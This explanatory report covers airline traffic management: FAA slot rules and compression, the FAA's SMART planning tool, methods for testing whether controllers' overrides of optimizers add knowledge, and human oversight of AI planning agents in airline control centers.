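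Reporting a delay could also hurt an airline. Suppose A1 is fine, but B1 has a problem and can't land before 12:15, which is the slot it would have had anyway. If airline B reports the new time, B1 drops behind A2 in the queue and lands at 12:45. The airline is penalized twice for the same fault, even though B2 moves up by 15 minutes.

The crews that Southwest lost track of in 2022 were trying to report where they were, so better phone lines would have helped. But a faster connection to the FAA would not help if the airline is better off withholding information.

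### What collaborative decision making changed

The FAA and the airlines rewrote the rules together in a program called collaborative decision making. In *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Work in the National Airspace System*, Smith, Billings and colleagues regard such changes to "the rules of the game" as one of the more powerful ways to influence how separate organizations make decisions.

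Under the new rules, the FAA rations slots by the original schedule. In the example, airline A receives the slots at 12:00 and 12:45 whether or not it reports that A1 has broken down. Airline B keeps the 12:15 slot for B1 even after reporting the delay. Reporting a breakdown or delay no longer changes an airline's share of the slots, so the airline gains nothing by hiding one.

Smith and colleagues explain that the FAA used to hold particular flights on the ground but now limits the number of arrivals for each airline. Each airline can then use slot substitution to decide which of its flights uses which slot. If A2 carries the 60 connecting passengers, airline A can put it first without explaining why. The FAA doesn't need to know the airline's priorities because it no longer makes the decision that depends on them.

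Sometimes none of an airline's flights can use one of its slots. Suppose airline A has cancelled A1, and A2 can't land before 12:15. The noon slot would go unused, and A2 would wait until 12:45. To prevent this, a procedure called compression uses a computer to look for another airline's flight that can take the empty slot. It finds B1, which moves up from 12:15 to 12:00. In exchange, airline A receives the 12:15 slot, which A2 can use.

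| After airline A cancels A1 | A2 lands | B1 lands | B2 lands | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, A reports at once | 12:30 | 12:00 | 12:15 | 60 minutes |
| Old rule, A reports after receiving its slots | 12:00 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 60 minutes |
| New rule, A reports at once and substitutes A2 | 12:00 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 60 minutes |
| New rule, A2 can't land before 12:15, no compression | 12:45 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 105 minutes |
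| New rule, A2 can't land before 12:15, with compression | 12:15 | 12:00 | 12:30 | 60 minutes |

With compression, A2 gains 30 minutes and B1 gains 15. The computer can only trade a slot that has been reported free, so Airline A now reduces its own delay by promptly giving up the slot, which reveals information only the airline had.

Rationing by schedule doesn't reduce the total delay on its own. In the first three rows the total is 60 minutes, and airline B does worse under the new rule than it did under the old one when airline A was honest. Airline B may still prefer the new rule, since next week it could be the airline with the broken aircraft. An airline could try to game the new rule by scheduling flights it expects to cancel, because each scheduled flight earns it a slot.

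Compression's effect on real delays is harder to establish than its logic. Smith and colleagues say that it makes the system more efficient by filling slots that would otherwise go unused, but their case study doesn't measure how many minutes of delay it saves. The drop from 105 minutes to 60 in the example exaggerates the likely gain, because one flight in four has been cancelled and the other airline happens to have a flight ready to move up.

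### Why competing airlines need a referee

Some dispatchers told Smith and colleagues that, given the right information, the airlines could sort out congestion by themselves. The Los Angeles flights show why this may not be enough. A 7:00 flight that got through on the northern route would save about 3.5 percent of its fuel, and one that traffic managers sent south used 0.4 percent more. With 16 out of 23 flights sent south, the average saving was about

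(7/23 × 3.5) − (16/23 × 0.4) ≈ 0.8 percent.

This assumes that the flights that got through saved as much as the others had been expected to save. If so, filing the northern route is worthwhile unless traffic managers send back about 90 percent of the flights. A dispatcher who knows about the noon rush may reasonably keep adding to it, because the airline gets the saving while traffic managers and other airlines deal with the crowding.

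De-icing creates a similar conflict. When heavy snow leaves an airport with one runway and aircraft depart in the order they join the queue, each airline hurries to de-ice its aircraft and join. The queue may become so long that some aircraft need de-icing again, which cost $1,200 to $1,500 per aircraft in the 1990s. All the airlines might be better off if they waited, but an airline that waits alone loses its place. In Boston, a computer system divided the departure slots among the airlines.

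Routes can conflict in the same way. A single flight that crosses the path of aircraft leaving a busy airport can delay departures there by 10 to 15 percent. The crossing route may save fuel for one airline while keeping another airline's passengers waiting on the ground. Even if both airlines knew about the delay, they would still need a way to decide which flight should give way.

Smith and colleagues therefore want a neutral referee for such cases that restricts the airlines as little as possible. They also suggest that a rule that seems unfair at one airport may be fair across many airports, because an airline that loses at one may gain at another. That depends on how evenly the conflicts are spread, and a small airline that flies mainly from one congested airport could lose repeatedly.

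### The FAA's AI planning tool

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to plan traffic around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence, which also makes Alaska Airlines' route-planning software, built the tool, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The Air Current reports that Palantir and Thales also competed to build it. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026).

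SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of air traffic controllers on duty. It uses them to predict where there will be too many aircraft and recommends changes to routes and schedules before the flights depart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the software could flag conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes, according to Quartz (2026). Shepardson reports that the FAA's initial plan was more modest and focused on rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather.

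The biggest change from the 1990s is timing. Traffic managers sent the Los Angeles flights south after takeoff. A tool that predicted the noon rush the evening before could give the dispatcher time to choose another route, load less fuel or leave a few minutes later. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* promises the agency and the airlines a shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity. If dispatchers can see the same congestion forecast as traffic managers, they would have much of the knowledge they lacked in 1995.

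It is less clear how the tool will get the information that airlines have. The FAA's list of what SMART analyzes includes airline schedules and "operational constraints". That phrase could cover crew hours or important connections, but it may refer only to airports and airspace. A new data system that the FAA bought with SMART is supposed to make exchanging live data with the airlines easier. That would help only if the airlines want to share what they know, and the slot rules show that their willingness depends on how the FAA uses the information.

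Suppose SMART recommends new departure times for three flights after a storm. The times fit the available airspace, but the third flight's crew will run out of legal hours ten minutes before the flight is due to leave. The airline would gladly swap the second and third flights. The FAA needs to know about the crew if it assigns each flight a time, but not if it gives the airline three slots to fill as it chooses.

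### Who decides, and whether an airline can refuse

FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that manage the airspace (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*). Local managers then decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and says that controllers will always be in charge, according to Shepardson.

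Within the FAA, this is management by permission, because a recommendation has no effect until a local manager approves it. The local manager is likely to know things that the specialists in Washington don't, such as how well a particular team is coping with the traffic. But the manager has no better way than the specialists of knowing an airline's priorities. If the facility changes a flight's route and the airline has no say, this is again management by directive for the airline.

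The airlines seem to have noticed this. Shortly before the launch, they still didn't know whether they could opt out, even after about three months of almost weekly meetings with the FAA. They also asked whether air traffic controllers would use the AI and whether airlines had to train their staff. Some worried that the FAA would cancel or reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. One industry official said people had been "freaking out". These details come from a Politico report of 18 September, as summarized in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

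According to Raw Story, the FAA calmed the airlines by replying that it would use the tool only in a limited way at first. That reply addresses how much the tool would affect them in the first months, but not whether they could refuse. In its fact sheet, the FAA says SMART will help the agency and the airlines "identify and agree on" the best routes and departure times, but doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The airlines were not hostile to the project itself; in June the head of their main trade association had welcomed it and said they were working closely with the FAA.

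The captain and dispatcher can still refuse to sign for a route they consider unsafe, but that does not help an airline that objects only to the cost.

A complete right to opt out would create problems too. If one airline keeps its preferred departure times while the others move theirs, it benefits from the lighter traffic without moving any flights itself. The New York procedure suggests a compromise, which is to let an airline exempt a flight if it accepts that the flight may have to wait on the ground. The FAA could also apply the slot rules by setting how many flights each airline must move and letting the airline choose which ones.

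### From Washington to the whole country

Raw Story reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had said a 90-day test would come before any wider use. The FAA started SMART around Washington on 21 September and announced 50 days later, on 10 November, that it was extending it to all 22 centers that manage high-altitude traffic across the country.

In between, more than two dozen members of Congress asked for a pause. They wrote in a letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA's November announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training.

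On 24 November two dozen House Democrats wrote again, complaining of the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asking which data the FAA had used to validate it and what would happen if it failed. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story, adds that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. The letter also mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, but a telecommunications fault caused that halt.

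The FAA reports that by 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total. The tool helped reroute fewer than four flights a day, at three airports that together handle very roughly 2,000 takeoffs and landings daily. The savings are useful for those flights, but 180 flights are too few to show how the tool will perform when it affects hundreds at once.

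Pope and Ryan both report the averages without saying what the FAA compared them with. If the 10 minutes are the difference between two predictions, the actual difference could be smaller, as it was for the airlines' expected fuel savings in the 1990s. The FAA could check by comparing the predicted and actual fuel use of the rerouted flights, as Smith and colleagues did. It would also need to measure the effect on other flights, since a shortcut for one aircraft can delay many departures. Only the airlines can say whether a flight that arrived ten minutes sooner was one they wanted to speed up.

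## How to tell whether an override adds knowledge

An airline can't tell from its log alone whether its controllers' overrides help, though it will probably start there. The log records what the tool proposed and what the controller did instead, but not what the rejected plan would have cost, because the airline flew only one of the two.

### One thousand proposals

In an invented example, a recovery optimizer makes 1,000 proposals in a year. Controllers accept 900 and override 100, mostly on days when crews are short and repair times are uncertain. Each override saves 5,000.

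| Average cost per case | 900 accepted | 100 overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's estimate for its own proposal | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Tool's estimate for the controller's plan | None | 28,000 |
| Actual cost of the plan the airline flew | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| What the tool's proposal would really have cost | 10,000 | 35,000 |

The airline never sees the 35,000. It does see that the overridden cases cost three times as much as the accepted ones. This is because the controllers overrode the harder cases, but a manager may conclude that overrides are expensive.

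A more careful manager might look only at those 100 cases and compare the actual cost, 30,000, with the tool's estimate for its own proposal, 25,000, so that each override seems to lose 5,000. Comparing the tool's estimates for its own proposal and the controllers' plan, as SWISS did in its one published case, gives a loss of 3,000. Both comparisons fail because the tool's estimates leave out whatever made the controllers object, such as a repair that was likely to overrun.

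Checking the tool's estimates against the final bills for accepted proposals would not reveal the problem either. Those estimates are correct in this example because controllers overrode the proposals where the tool was wrong. If the airline banned overrides because of its log, its total costs would rise from 12 million to 12.5 million.

The error can also make the controllers look better than they are. If they override mostly on quiet days, when they have time to look for a better plan, the overridden cases will cost less than the others even if every override wastes money.

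### Writing down the reason first

The easiest remedy is to have controllers record their reasons when they override, before hindsight can change them. A reason is most useful if it contains a prediction that someone can check. For example, the airline can check "This repair will take more than three hours" because mechanics normally finish the repair whichever aircraft flies the route. Similarly, weather records show whether a storm cleared even if the dispatcher sent the flight around it. The airline can therefore find out whether the prediction was right, even though nobody flew the rejected plan.

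Even when the controller's prediction is correct, the override may have been a mistake, since swapping the aircraft may have cost more than a three-hour wait. Mechanics may also slow down once nobody needs the aircraft, which would make the prediction look better than it was. Controllers can't always say what made them doubt a proposal. To learn how often controllers miss a problem, the airline would also have to ask them for predictions on a random sample of the proposals they accept.

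*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends keeping the tool's output together with descriptions of how people used it. In a control center, the output and the data behind it have to be saved immediately, because by the next day the database may contain a corrected repair time that the tool never had.

Good records matter even more if the tool learns from past decisions. CRA's *Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing*, a summary of research on price-setting, points out that managers' overrides change the sales data the algorithm learns from. An airline's tool would have a similar problem, because each override leaves no record of how the tool's own plan would have turned out.

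### Replaying the disruption

Analysts can use a simulator to test the plan that the airline rejected. They load the state of the network at the moment of the decision, run both plans with the repair times and weather that followed, and compare the costs.

The comparison depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator uses the tool's cost model and the same one-hour repair estimate, it will favor the tool's plan again. Using the actual repair time corrects that error, but the simulator will still leave out costs such as those of an exhausted ground crew. It also needs a rule for what controllers would have done next. They would have changed the tool's plan once the repair overran, so a simulation that leaves the plan unchanged will make the override look too good. As a basic check, analysts can simulate the plan the airline flew and see whether the simulated cost matches the real one.

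The result of a single replay also depends on luck. A controller who swaps an aircraft because there is an even chance of a four-hour repair has made a reasonable decision, but half the time the swap will look like a mistake. A fairer test would replay the disruption with the full range of repair times that seemed possible when the controller decided, or average the results over many disruptions.

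### Letting chance decide which overrides take effect

An airline can avoid most of this modelling with an experiment. Controllers submit their overrides as usual, and a computer carries out a random half of them and uses the tool's proposal for the rest. Both halves consist of cases that a controller wanted to override, so neither is harder on average. In the example above, the cases with overrides would cost about 30,000 each on average, and those with the tool's proposal about 35,000.

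Such an experiment can be slow and expensive. If the costs in each half have a standard deviation of 20,000, the airline would need about 250 cases in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 overrides a year, that would take five years, and blocking 250 good overrides would cost the airline 1.25 million. The method is better suited to small, frequent decisions, such as which of two similar aircraft flies a route tomorrow. It is unsuitable for anything that affects safety, and in the United States a flight can't legally leave if its dispatcher refuses to release it.

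The experiment also assumes that blocking one override does not affect other cases. It may, because the aircraft that the controller wanted to swap in stays free for someone else to use. The airline could reduce this problem by randomizing whole days or separate fleets. Controllers might also stop looking for problems if they know that a computer may block their overrides.

*Discretion in the Loop* suggests randomly assigning people to cases instead. An airline could assign controllers to shifts at random and compare those who override often with those who rarely do. This doesn't require blocking any overrides, but controllers who override often may also be better or worse at the rest of their work.

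### Experiments in retail

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment of this kind with a chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's tool proposed dropping products that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space, but its buyers rejected more than half of these proposals. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the chain followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

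Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but they increased it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. The tool had no sales history for these products, but the buyers talked to manufacturers, who already supplied the same parts to car dealers for repairs under warranty. Most of the chain's products were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones. If the chain had looked only at the average, it might have abolished overrides and lost the buyers' knowledge of new products.

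The online fashion retailer Zalando found a similar mixture. An algorithm sets its prices by default, and managers can replace them with larger discounts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, first tested only overrides that Zalando's forecasts rated in the worse half, because blocking those carried less business risk. The experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers who proposed the discounts did not know about it. The researchers randomized groups of similar products together to limit the effect of one product's price on another's sales.

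Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 percent, cut revenue by 60 percent and increased profit by 237 percent. The profit increase is probably so large partly because the products had been making little profit. The overrides did badly partly because managers gave a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary the discount by country.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell by 38 percent on the products that managers had tried to reprice, with no clear effect on profit. Blocking the half of overrides that the forecasts rated better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though that increase could have been due to chance.

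Zalando used its own forecasts to sort the overrides, then checked the forecasts against actual profits in both groups. An airline could do the same with its cost model, but judging controllers by the model alone would be a mistake. Blocking a discount may also leave unsold clothes that need a bigger discount later in the season, and the two-week experiments by Huelden and colleagues were too short to show such effects.

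### A test for knowledge the tool lacks

If an airline can't block overrides, it can still look for evidence in its records. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether people's decisions help predict an outcome after accounting for everything the algorithm sees. Let *X* be the data available to the algorithm, *D* the person's decision or prediction, and *Y* the outcome. The test starts from the assumption that the person adds nothing:

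*Y* and *D* are independent, given *X*.

If this is true, then among cases that look the same to the algorithm, the person's decision says nothing about how each will turn out. The test works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with *X*, *D* and *Y* for each.
2. Find pairs of cases in which *X* is identical or nearly so.
3. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the person's two decisions. Then count the errors again.
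5. Repeat step 4 many times, for example 1,000, starting from the original decisions each time.
6. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones, breaking ties at random. If this share is very small, the person probably knew something that *X* does not contain.

Suppose two aircraft have the same fault at the same airport, and the database lists one hour for each repair. A controller predicts that the first repair will overrun and the second will not, and is right both times. Swapping the two predictions would make both wrong. If the two predictions or the two outcomes had been the same, swapping would not change the number of errors. So only pairs in which both differ provide evidence that the controller can tell the repairs apart. If the controller is right in nine of ten such pairs, the result is convincing, because someone guessing would do that well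 only about 1 percent of the time.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, calculated from nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure, can guide these decisions. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within that time.

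| Who to admit | Share admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

By these figures, a simple rule based on the score does about as well as the doctors or better. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. A result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors could have known, for instance, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

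So people can have useful knowledge and still make worse decisions overall than an algorithm. Passing the test shows that they have such knowledge, but not that their overrides save money. People with useful knowledge can also fail the test if there are too few informative pairs. With only 100 pairs of patients, the same doctors would have narrowly failed at the usual 5 percent significance level.

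The test would also be hard for an airline to use because a recovery optimizer uses data on the whole network, and no two days are alike. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work well when *X* contains so much data. They suggest using only the algorithm's prediction as *X*, but then the test shows only that people improve on that prediction. A better algorithm might find the information people added in the existing data.

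The test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. Swapping an aircraft changes the delay, so the delay can't serve as *Y*. The test is therefore better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a repair will overrun or a storm will clear, than to whole recovery plans.

A later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), uses the same idea to find groups of cases that look alike to an algorithm but that people can tell apart. Adding human judgment improves the predictions in those groups, even when the algorithm is better on average. An airline might find, for example, that controllers improve repair estimates a lot at small airports but not at all at the hub.

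Whether an override adds knowledge can depend on who makes it as well as on the case. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations, and that one study found a subset of judges who did better than the algorithm. But the review also cites research on sentencing in which a defendant's race, age and employment predicted when judges departed from the advice, so a consistent pattern of overrides need not reflect useful knowledge. An airline that identified its best controllers by comparing their results with the optimizer's would have to check them on new cases, because the best record in any group may be due to luck.

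### When people know something but use it badly

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, shows how an override can contain both knowledge and error. It studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a spare-parts chain. The merchants could change the sales forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide how much to stock. Their changes raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with leaving the forecast alone.

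This is the opposite of the result for car-parts buyers in 2020. One possible reason is that those buyers could reject the tool's final decision, while these merchants corrected one of its inputs and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. But the experiments involved different decisions, so we can't tell from them whether this caused the difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margins, and the changes reduced profit on some products with lower margins.

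The researchers' calculation explains why knowledge alone is not enough. Let *e* be the error in the tool's forecast and *h* the change that a merchant makes. The variance of the new error is

var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2 cov(*e*, *h*).

The middle term is always positive unless every change is the same, so adjusting forecasts adds variance. The last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the overall variance only if the last term removes more than the middle term adds. At the spare-parts chain, the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of roughly 1,770. If the changes had matched the tool's errors only half as well, they would have removed about 2,065 while still adding 2,360, making the forecasts slightly worse even though the merchants knew something useful.

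In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong report an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had this extra information. This increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent.

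A controller with the same habit might always settle halfway between the tool's estimate and their own. Suppose the tool predicts a one-hour repair, but the mechanic has told the controller it will take four. The controller settles on two and a half hours, which is far too low because it gives the tool too much weight. On another day, the tool correctly predicts one hour, but the controller guesses two without calling anyone and settles on one and a half, which gives the tool too little weight.

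Participants made 25 percent smaller errors when they could see which kinds of data the algorithm used. In a further experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information that they alone had, and errors fell by 34 percent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. A controller who has called nobody, and so has no such information, would answer zero.

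*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. A controller would make this mistake by taking the tool's estimate as confirmation of a maintenance report when the tool got its figure from that report. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. They conclude that it is best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. In a control center this would work only if the tool's confidence fell when information was missing, but a repair time entered as "one hour" gives no sign that anything is missing.

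Some overrides have nothing to do with knowledge. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, sometimes because they had a better solution and sometimes because they couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated packing plan. A controller may likewise reject a plan because it contains more changes than the team can make in time.

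The researchers trained a new algorithm to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent of these packages, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. This shows that overrides can help designers improve a tool, but not how many of the original overrides were right, because the experiment randomized the algorithm and not the workers' freedom to override it.

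### The nearest airline experiment

The closest example from an airline concerns ticket sales. *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (2003) describes an experiment at US Airways that separated the effect of the software that decides which fares to offer from that of the analysts who adjust it. The analysts raised revenue by up to 3 percent.

An airline makes such decisions for thousands of flights, and a mistake on one rarely strands a crew somewhere else. It can therefore compare many similar cases, which is much harder during a storm. No airline appears to have published a comparable experiment on disruption recovery. SWISS and Alaska Airlines may be in the best position to run one, because both have kept years of proposals. Both also use their tools partly for decisions about fuel and flying time, where blocking an override for a few weeks would do little harm.

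## AI planning agents in the control center: designing human oversight

The solvers at SWISS and KLM search for a plan, and people carry it out. An AI planning agent could do both. Several companies promoted agents for airline operations in 2026, but those behind the best-documented agents for disruption recovery were still looking for airlines to help develop them.

### Announced and in use

Jeppesen ForeFlight, an aviation data and software company that separated from Boeing in 2025, introduced its first three airline agents in October 2026. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) describes them: Trip Trading helps crew members swap trips, Target Mastery helps planners draw up crew schedules, and Augmented Ops Control assesses ways to respond to disruptions that involve aircraft or crews. The company was seeking airlines for a development phase and expected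 a broader rollout in early 2027. It plans to add hundreds of agents, according to *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight* (Daleo, 2026).

Ryan reports that the agents make recommendations and give reasons, while airline staff remain responsible for acting on them. But each airline decides how much human approval to require. Jeppesen ForeFlight's (2026) announcement of the underlying platform offered airlines "as much or as little human control" over key decisions as they need, so two airlines could run the same agent under very different supervision.

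Conventional solvers are further along. In December 2026 the same company released a crew recovery optimizer that generates several options for controllers to compare. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds Optimized Crew Tracking Solution* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Lufthansa Cargo already uses it and SWISS plans to. CAPA's *GE Aerospace staff data scientist* reports that a GE data scientist said in July that three major US airlines use GE's network recovery solver.

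The agents that people have worked with do narrower jobs. At Incheon Airport in South Korea, duty officers tried one in the airport's operations center for six months. It combines live weather warnings and news with the airport's procedures, proposes next steps and drafts messages to staff, according to ATC News' *Incheon Airport’s Integrated Airport Operations Center cuts weather warning response time* (2026). Officers responded to weather warnings up to 65 percent faster, and people still made the decisions, as Business Quarter's *Airport AI trial reduces disruption response times* (2026) notes. However, response time doesn't measure whether officers sent the right alerts.

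Amadeus' *Airlines in the agentic age*, a 2026 paper from a travel software supplier, reports that Icelandair had a handful of agents, each handling a separate workflow, but had not yet built systems in which several agents work together. Amadeus is testing an agent that takes a passenger's call, changes the ticket and starts the payment. Agents that change records themselves may therefore become common in ticketing before disruption recovery. Macaulay's *AI Takes Flight* puts the share of airlines using AI in core operations at 63 percent, but that figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many airlines use such agents.

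### What an agent adds to a solver

A solver takes the state of the airline, the permitted plans and the costs as given. An agent built on a language model can revise all of them during a conversation. If a controller types "the mechanic isn't sure the new pump fits", the agent can turn that into a range of repair times and run the solver again. It can also ask the crew scheduler a question, change a crew's record, request hotel rooms and write an explanation of its plan.

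The same abilities create new ways to fail. The agent may misread the sentence about the pump, or change records before anyone notices the mistake. Its explanation may persuade people to accept a poor plan. In the flight-planning experiments of the 1990s, a route shown on a map, with no argument for it, was enough to change what pilots chose.

Jeppesen ForeFlight promises a "why-trail" for every recommendation, covering the inputs, constraints, alternatives and remaining uncertainty. This would help a controller if it recorded the figures used in the calculation. But if a language model wrote the trail afterwards, it could sound convincing and still omit the assumption that determined the recommendation.

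Language models also don't guarantee that a plan is legal. An Amadeus engineer quoted in the company's paper says that AI is inherently probabilistic and cannot on its own provide the predictability airlines need. An airline can let the agent handle the conversation and have a solver check every plan against the crew and maintenance rules, but the solver can only check rules that someone has entered.

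Asking questions is the most useful of the new abilities, and its value is easy to calculate for the leaking pump. Waiting costs 10,000 if the repair takes one hour and 40,000 if it takes four, and swapping the aircraft costs 18,000. If the chance of a long repair is 30 percent, the best choice without more information is to swap. If the mechanic can say which it will be, the airline waits in the good case and swaps in the bad one, at an average cost of

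0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 18,000 = 12,400.

The answer is worth 5,600, far more than a phone call costs. If the chance of a long repair is only 1 percent, the answer is worth 220, and an agent that asked about every such repair would waste a lot of mechanics' time.

This calculation depends on the agent treating the repair time as uncertain. If the database lists one hour and the agent takes that as fact, asking appears to have no value, so the agent doesn't ask. An agent that can ask questions may therefore fail to do so when its information is wrong.

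### Letting staff enter what the software lacks

The airline cases suggest several ways to supervise AI planning agents, though these are inferences and developers have built only some of them. One existing tool, for bus operations, lets staff quickly enter what they know and get a new plan.

*Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes a tool that advises Chicago Transit Authority supervisors how long to hold a bus to keep the gaps between buses even. Much of what supervisors needed to know was on paper or came by radio. If a driver didn't show up for work, for instance, the garage clerk knew first, and the supervisor might hear late or not at all. With the tool, the clerk marks the trip as cancelled, and the supervisor confirms each hold after telling the driver. The software recalculates the gaps and its advice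 for the next buses after either entry.

The simplest rule in the tool shows what one entry can do:

hold = half of (gap to the bus behind − gap to the bus ahead), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a bus is 4 minutes behind the one ahead and 10 minutes ahead of the next. The rule holds it for 3 minutes, which makes both gaps 7 minutes. If the clerk reports that the next trip is cancelled and the one after it is 18 minutes away, the rule holds the bus for 7 minutes instead, which makes both gaps 11 minutes. Without that report, the rule would still hold the bus for 3 minutes, and passengers would face gaps of 7 and 15 minutes.

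Most of the advice came from a reinforcement learning model, trained by trial and error in a simulation. Rodriguez and colleagues expected it to make mistakes when data were missing or a situation differed from its training. They limited how long it could hold a bus and how late it could make one, and displayed the simple rule's answer as an alternative. They also trained it with simulated drivers who carried out only part of each hold.

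| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before the trial | 7.25 minutes | 8.28 minutes | 5.13 minutes |
| Average wait during the trial | 6.62 minutes | 6.63 minutes | 4.83 minutes |
| Trips per day before the trial | 20.7 | 20.9 | 43.3 |
| Trips per day during the trial | 21.2 | 22.2 | 41.7 |

Waits fell even though drivers followed only 35 percent of the instructions on Route 81 and 57 percent on Route 66. But the trials lasted one week in 2022 and two weeks in 2023, and their baseline was the weeks just before. Route 81 also ran 6 percent more afternoon trips, which alone would have shortened waits by about 6 percent, compared with the total fall of 20 percent. The agency also assigned extra supervisors to both routes. The trials show that busy staff can use such a tool, but not how much of the improvement came from the facts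 they entered.

Supervisors also used the tool's information eight times to turn a badly delayed bus around before the end of its route so that it could start its next trip on time. The tool didn't recommend these early turns. Supervisors made them using the kind of informal knowledge airline controllers have, and the records of those eight trips could help developers add the option.

In an airline control center, an agent could spare staff the kind of typing that overwhelmed Southwest's crew schedulers. A controller would say "one hour or four, even odds", and the agent would enter two repair times, each with a 50% probability. It should show the controller that entry before replanning, because a misheard number would otherwise reach every desk at once. Checking takes a few seconds each time, and in a storm people may confirm entries without reading them. Some will also withhold information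 if reporting it hurts them, as airlines did when reporting a cancellation could lose them a slot. A station might not report spare de-icing capacity, for example, because it may then receive more flights.

### How old is each fact?

Southwest's software kept assigning crews from records that were hours out of date. An agent can reveal outdated records by showing the age and source of every fact a plan relies on. When the facts are too old, it should stop planning with them and request an update.

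The right limit depends on how fast things are changing. If each crew's record changes on average once every *m* hours, and a plan relies on *n* independent records that are *t* hours old, the chance that all of them are still correct is

*e*^(−*nt*/*m*).

The table shows this chance for a plan that relies on 30 crews.

| Age of the records | Quiet day, one change per 200 hours | Storm, one change per 20 hours |
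|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 5% |

A one-hour limit that works well on a quiet day would let through mostly broken plans in a storm, so the airline has to tighten the limit as changes become more frequent. That is also when staff have the least time to update records.

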